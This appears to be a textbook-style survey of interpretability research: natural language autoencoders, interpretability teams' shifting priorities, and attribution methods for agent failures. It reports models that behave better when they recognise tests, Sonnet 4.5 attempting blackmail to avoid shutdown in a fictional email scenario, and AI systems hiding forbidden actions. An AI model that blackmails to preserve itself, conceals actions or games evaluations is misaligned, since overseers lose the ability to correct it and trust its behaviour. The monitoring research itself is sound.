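A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary prose, so it can express relations that a list of words leaves out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

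‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the original activation, V(h) the verbaliser's text and R(V(h)) the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient training. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation comes to the original.

Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise text, and first trained both copies on those summaries. At this stage the rebuilt activations explained about 30% to 40% of the variation in the originals, and this rose to 60% to 80% by the end of training.

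They tried the method on the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and suggested endings with "rabbit" and "habit". To test the description, they edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model at the line break. One new line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

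With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering succeeded only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines. The result supports the earlier finding that activations at the line break influence the rhyme. It is less specific than the experiment on Haiku, because the edit also replaced the carrot with cheese, which could make "mouse" more likely even if the model had not planned a rhyme.

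### How a fluent description can be wrong

The description of the couplet also contains mistakes. It mentions a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that is not in the prompt, and it gives "rabbit" as the last word before the line break, where the prompt has "grab it". A reader who didn't know the prompt could think the model had already read "rabbit", when it may be planning to write it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. They found that the descriptions often get details wrong but usually get the theme right. For example, a description of a text about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes.

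Training rewards any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, so it does not directly reward truth. A false detail is not penalized if the reconstructor has learned to ignore it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares versions that start from plausible guesses about activations with versions that start from implausible ones. It does not call any guess "true", because nobody has a record of the underlying computation to check the guesses against.

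Like an overly powerful probe, the verbaliser might also infer a plan that the original model had not made. It is a complete language model, so if the activation encodes only a carrot and the sound of "grab it", the verbaliser could infer "rabbit" from those. A correct description of the prompt does not rule this out, because a model that had only read the prompt could produce one too.

The researchers therefore checked several descriptions by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. One of these prompts mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

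The researchers could not check directly whether a model believed it was being tested, so they checked whether the descriptions varied as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluations than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. In another test, AI agents with access to the descriptions were better at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly. These checks support using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, but they don't measure how often a description gets the steps of a plan right.

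### Two teams change their priorities

The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders reveal information without a full account of the components that produced it. Two leading interpretability teams now prioritize this kind of work over complete reverse-engineering.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, their own and other people's, and wrote that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that matters most today, which involves large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. They now choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding the hidden goal of a specially trained model. They start with simple methods, including prompting,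 probes and reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only if these fail.

Sparse autoencoders were Nanda and colleagues' main example of what had gone wrong. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a small number of features, but could not tell what a given level of accuracy was good for. They learned more by testing a concrete prediction, that probes built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was largely false.

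They cite Anthropic's safety tests of Sonnet 4.5 as a success. The rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers did not need to know how the model recognises a test to do this.

Anthropic's team followed on December 3, 2026, when Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully through their components. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that written reasoning has become weaker evidence, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than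 earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

One commenter on DeepMind's post disagreed with the change, arguing that researchers who select projects for their foreseeable impact will miss the most important discoveries, whose uses are almost impossible to predict. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Nanda and colleagues don't claim that reverse-engineering is useless or should stop.

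Some recent work suggests that reading a model's unwritten reasoning may be easier than researchers had feared. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the Jacobian lens to read what single neurons add to a model's activations, instead of looking only at what makes them active. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Readable neurons would give researchers better parts to work with, but researchers would still have to find out how those parts produce a plan.

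### Knowing the plan but not how the model made it

For monitoring, the name of a plan may be enough, because an overseer could act on it without knowing which components had produced it. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.5 read fictional emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. The lens ranked "leverage" and "threatening" highly before the model had written anything. Earlier in the prompt, it also ranked "fake" and "fictional" highly. When the researchers removed words like "fake" and "fictional" from the activations, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none of 180 before.

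Repairing a planner takes more than reading its plans. When the Sokoban network's plans faded on large boards, Taufeeque and colleagues could repair them only because they knew which kernels extend a path. They could have seen the failure from a readout of the plan alone, but not how to fix it.

It also gives little basis for predicting what a model will do when circumstances change. If a readout from the corridor robot contained the words "key" and "right", the robot could be comparing routes or following a memorised rule.

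## Language-model agents that act over many steps

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model acts as well as writes. The model reads a request, chooses an action such as searching a database or clicking a link, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task or gives up. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write the trajectory, the full record of one run, as

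τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where sₜ is the agent's state at step t, aₜ the action it takes and oₜ the result it observes. A trajectory can have dozens or hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that one early decision may introduce the error that makes the whole task fail.

### One wrong note in a booking

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from Toronto to Vancouver that lands by 15:00 on Tuesday.

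| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the customer's profile | Name and payment card |
| 2 | Writes a note for later steps | "Must land by 5 p.m. on Tuesday" |
| 3–9 | Searches for flights and compares fares | A list of twelve flights |
| 10 | Books the cheapest flight that lands by 5 p.m. | Confirmation of a flight that lands at 16:20 |

At step 2, the agent wrote 15:00 as 5 p.m. in its note, and every later step was reasonable given that note. The booking went through, so no error message appeared.

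An attribution method applied to step 10 would probably give high scores to the note and to the chosen flight's entry in the list, and it would be right to, since both determined the choice. But the error is in the note, which the agent wrote at step 2, and a researcher who asks only which inputs mattered at step 10 won't examine how the agent produced it. Tracing the scores back through earlier text, as multi-token attribution does for written reasoning, could link the booking to the note and the note to the customer's request. But the scores would measure only influence, so they wouldn't show that the note contradicts the request.

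The agent could also have caught the mistake by rereading the request before it paid. Attribution can't score that check because the agent never made it, so the trajectory contains no text for it.

### Attribution compared with log checks

Someone who reads the log can compare the note with the request. Chaduvula and colleagues compared this kind of check with attribution and concluded that attribution cannot reliably diagnose failures in trajectories.

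They began with an ordinary classification task, distinguishing information technology job postings from others. They used standard attribution methods to rank the words by importance, and measured how well the rankings held up when the input changed slightly. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network. The logistic regression adds up a learned weight for each word or two-word phrase, and people can read those weights directly. The correlations measure only how stable the rankings are, so a high one doesn't show that a ranking is correct.

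For the agent setting, they used 50 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark TAU-bench, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the agent, and 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. GPT-5 then read each log without seeing the outcome and flagged violations of six rules. One rule requires the agent to track the state of the task consistently. The wrong note in the booking example would violate this rule.

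| Benchmark and violation | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: inconsistent state tracking | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Airline: incorrect use of a tool | 31.6% | 45.2% |
| AssistantBench: inconsistent state tracking | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| AssistantBench: poor choice of tool | 48.4% | 0% |

Inconsistent state tracking was 2.7 times as common in failed airline runs as in successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this flag and 73.5% of those without it. The samples are small, as the paper's percentages correspond to flags in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although it elsewhere counts 22 failures. The pattern did not recur on AssistantBench, but only two runs succeeded there, so that comparison provides almost no evidence.

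Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one for each rule, and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. They then computed Shapley values for this regression, but did not apply attribution to the agent's own model. The most influential rules in the regression were keeping to the customer's goal (0.47), tracking state (0.42) and using tools correctly (0.42).

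These scores could not have located an error at step 2, because the six values contain no information about steps, whereas GPT-5 had the whole log. The experiment shows only that attribution cannot recover details that a summary has left out. It did not test attribution on the text the agent read or on activations inside its model. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method supports mainly correlational conclusions. They did not measure how often the flags pointed to the step where a failure began.

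Methods that read logs have had modest success at identifying the decisive step in a failure. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed trajectories, *FALAT* (2026) identified that step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated trajectories and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. *DeFA* (2026) first maps how the events in a log depend on one another, and reports gains of 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points over other methods on the same benchmark.

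### Attribution on the agent's own trajectory

Attribution can also work directly on a trajectory. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the record to the model one component at a time and measure how much more probable the agent's eventual action becomes:

gᵢ = log p(a | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(a | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

where a is the action and c₁ to cᵢ are the components revealed so far, such as messages, notes and search results. They then look inside the components with the largest gains, and score each sentence by removing it and by testing it alone.

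In one case, a financial assistant instructed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. An earlier message, in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, received the highest score. The agent had made no explicit error, so a method that looks only for failed steps would have found nothing. However, the evidence comes from eight cases that the researchers constructed, all with Llama 3.1 70B.

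*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 1,351 trajectories. Language models marked the root cause of an action in each trajectory, and human reviewers checked the labels. The cause came up to 23 components before the action. Qian and colleagues' method ranked the cause first in 36.9% of cases overall. Its rate was 62.1% for actions that served the user's task, 34.1% for unsafe actions and 15.4% for refusals. Leave-one-out, which removes one component from the complete record, did worse on actions that served the user's task (37.2%). But it found the cause of about 60% of the unsafe actions from two of the three sources, compared with about a third for Qian and colleagues' method.

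The two methods treat interacting causes differently. In the booking example, the model can't name the flight until the list appears, so revealing the record in order gives the list most of the credit, although the note is just as necessary. Leave-one-out would show that both matter. But if the agent had copied its note at step 6, removing either copy would change little, so leave-one-out would miss the note's importance.

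### Removing the constraints and the goal

In an earlier study, *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the same idea to investigate why agents planned so badly. In October 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved only 15.6% of the tasks in TravelPlanner, a benchmark that involves planning trips with budgets and other requirements. The researchers measured how much constraints and goals influenced the plans that open models from that period produced on TravelPlanner and Blocksworld.

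They call their method permutation feature importance, which normally means shuffling the values of a feature. In practice, they replaced part of the prompt with an empty token. The score of part i for word j of the plan is

Sᵢⱼ = P(yⱼ | X, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) − P(yⱼ | X̂ᵢ, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where X is the full prompt, X̂ᵢ the prompt without part i, and y₁ to yⱼ₋₁ the plan so far. If the model gives "stack" a probability of 0.8 with the rules and 0.7 without them, the rules score 0.1. Xie and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that 100 would mean a dominant influence.

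The constraints scored below 25 for every model. The goal's influence fell as the plan went on, and success rates were also lower for longer plans. Xie and colleagues conclude that the constraints have too little influence on what agents do, as does the goal later in the plan.

The results of this calculation have other possible explanations. The calculation keeps the earlier part of the plan, which may already reflect the goal, so removing the goal from the prompt would matter less at later steps even for an agent still pursuing it. A low score for a constraint is also ambiguous. One fine-tuned model solved 45.4% of the Blocksworld puzzles whether or not the prompt contained the constraints, probably because it had learned the rules during training. Llama 3.1 70B, without fine-tuning, dropped from 38.8% to 9.8% when the researchers removed all the constraints.

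Xie and colleagues also scored the rules for each Blocksworld action separately, and found that the rules had little influence on the actions they govern. But separate scores can't show how rules work together. Suppose one rule allows the hand to hold only one block, and another requires the hand to be empty before it picks up a block. Either rule alone forbids picking up a second block, so each may score close to zero when removed separately, even though the plan would change if both were missing. To detect this, researchers would have to remove the two rules together as well as one at a time. They would also have to let the model write a new plan, since a lower probability for the old plan doesn't show what the model would do instead.

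### Acting on web elements that do not exist

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as it used live websites. At each step, the prompt listed every action available on the page, and the model had to choose one. Across 300 runs, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website, the model tried to type into a search field that the page didn't have, when it could have clicked "Shop".

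In the last quarter of the model's 28 layers, the logit lens translated the activations for invented actions into generic labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", but translated those for valid actions into words from the actual page. When it invents an action, the model seems to settle on a plausible strategy without fitting it to the website.

Before the model had written anything, linear probes could predict whether it would invent an action, with an AUC of 0.80. Aghzal and colleagues interpret this as an early commitment to the action. A probe could reach the same score by recognising pages on which the model often fails, so they also steered the model along the probes' directions. The table compares steering with changing individual components.

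| Intervention | Invented actions corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steering where the model starts to name the page element | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same steering, with the action list in another format | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Strengthening the attention heads in layer 22 and weakening feed-forward layers 22 to 24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |

Steering clearly reduced the error, but the steering direction partly depended on how the prompt was laid out. Changing the action list from JSON to a numbered list lowered the correction rate by 27 percentage points. The steering results also appear to rest on few cases, since all the correction rates in the original format are multiples of 1/41. An action counted as "corrected" if it existed on the page. Aghzal and colleagues did not report whether the corrected actions were useful or whether the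 agent completed more tasks.

They had less success finding the components responsible. Disrupting single attention heads or feed-forward layers could make valid actions invalid, but tended to produce garbled code instead of plausible inventions like "Search make, model, or keyword". The 8.9% in the table was the best result from many combinations. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not help either, because the features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

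To find out which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers took cases where the model had written "Search" and added noise to one part at a time. They then restored the original activations layer by layer. Restoring one late layer raised the probability of "Search" by up to 0.36 when the noise was in the action list, but by less than 0.02 when it was in the task description. This shows that the action list affects the mistake, but not which features of a given list cause it.

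The agent did not always need the list to choose a valid action. In half of the valid steps, it had already used the same element, and either the list or its history was enough to choose that element again. When noise made the list unreadable in these steps, the agent could copy the element from its history.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to create pairs of runs for activation patching that differed in only one way. They deleted the valid action the agent had chosen and reran the step. The agent invented an action in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the two runs chose the same action only 28% of the time and were often on very different pages, so swapping activations between them would no longer isolate one cause.

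### A chain of attribution

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a position paper by the same team, separates surface-level failures, such as a badly formed command, from trajectory-level failures, which develop over several steps. An agent may make a wrong decision and then carry out many steps correctly before anything visibly fails, so methods that examine only the final step may analyse the wrong computation. The outcome also depends on the website, which is outside the model.

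Aghzal and colleagues propose a multi-level "chain of attribution" that combines behavioural analysis with evidence from inside the model. Behavioural tests can show when an agent fails. Internal methods could show how the model commits to a bad plan, which might let developers detect the commitment before the agent acts on it. The team also calls for benchmarks with known causes of failure, and for sparse autoencoders trained on agent trajectories.

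The benefit of examining a model's internals, as well as its transcript, is still unproven. In experiments with a system called CHIVE, Anthropic asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

In the booking example, a chain could start with a log check that shows that the note contradicts the request. Replacing "5 p.m." with "3 p.m." in the note and rerunning step 10 would test whether the note caused the wrong booking. The log would not show whether the model had misread "15:00" or had overlooked it and written down a typical time. To find out, researchers could patch activations at step 2 between two runs whose requests differ only in the time, before the runs diverge.
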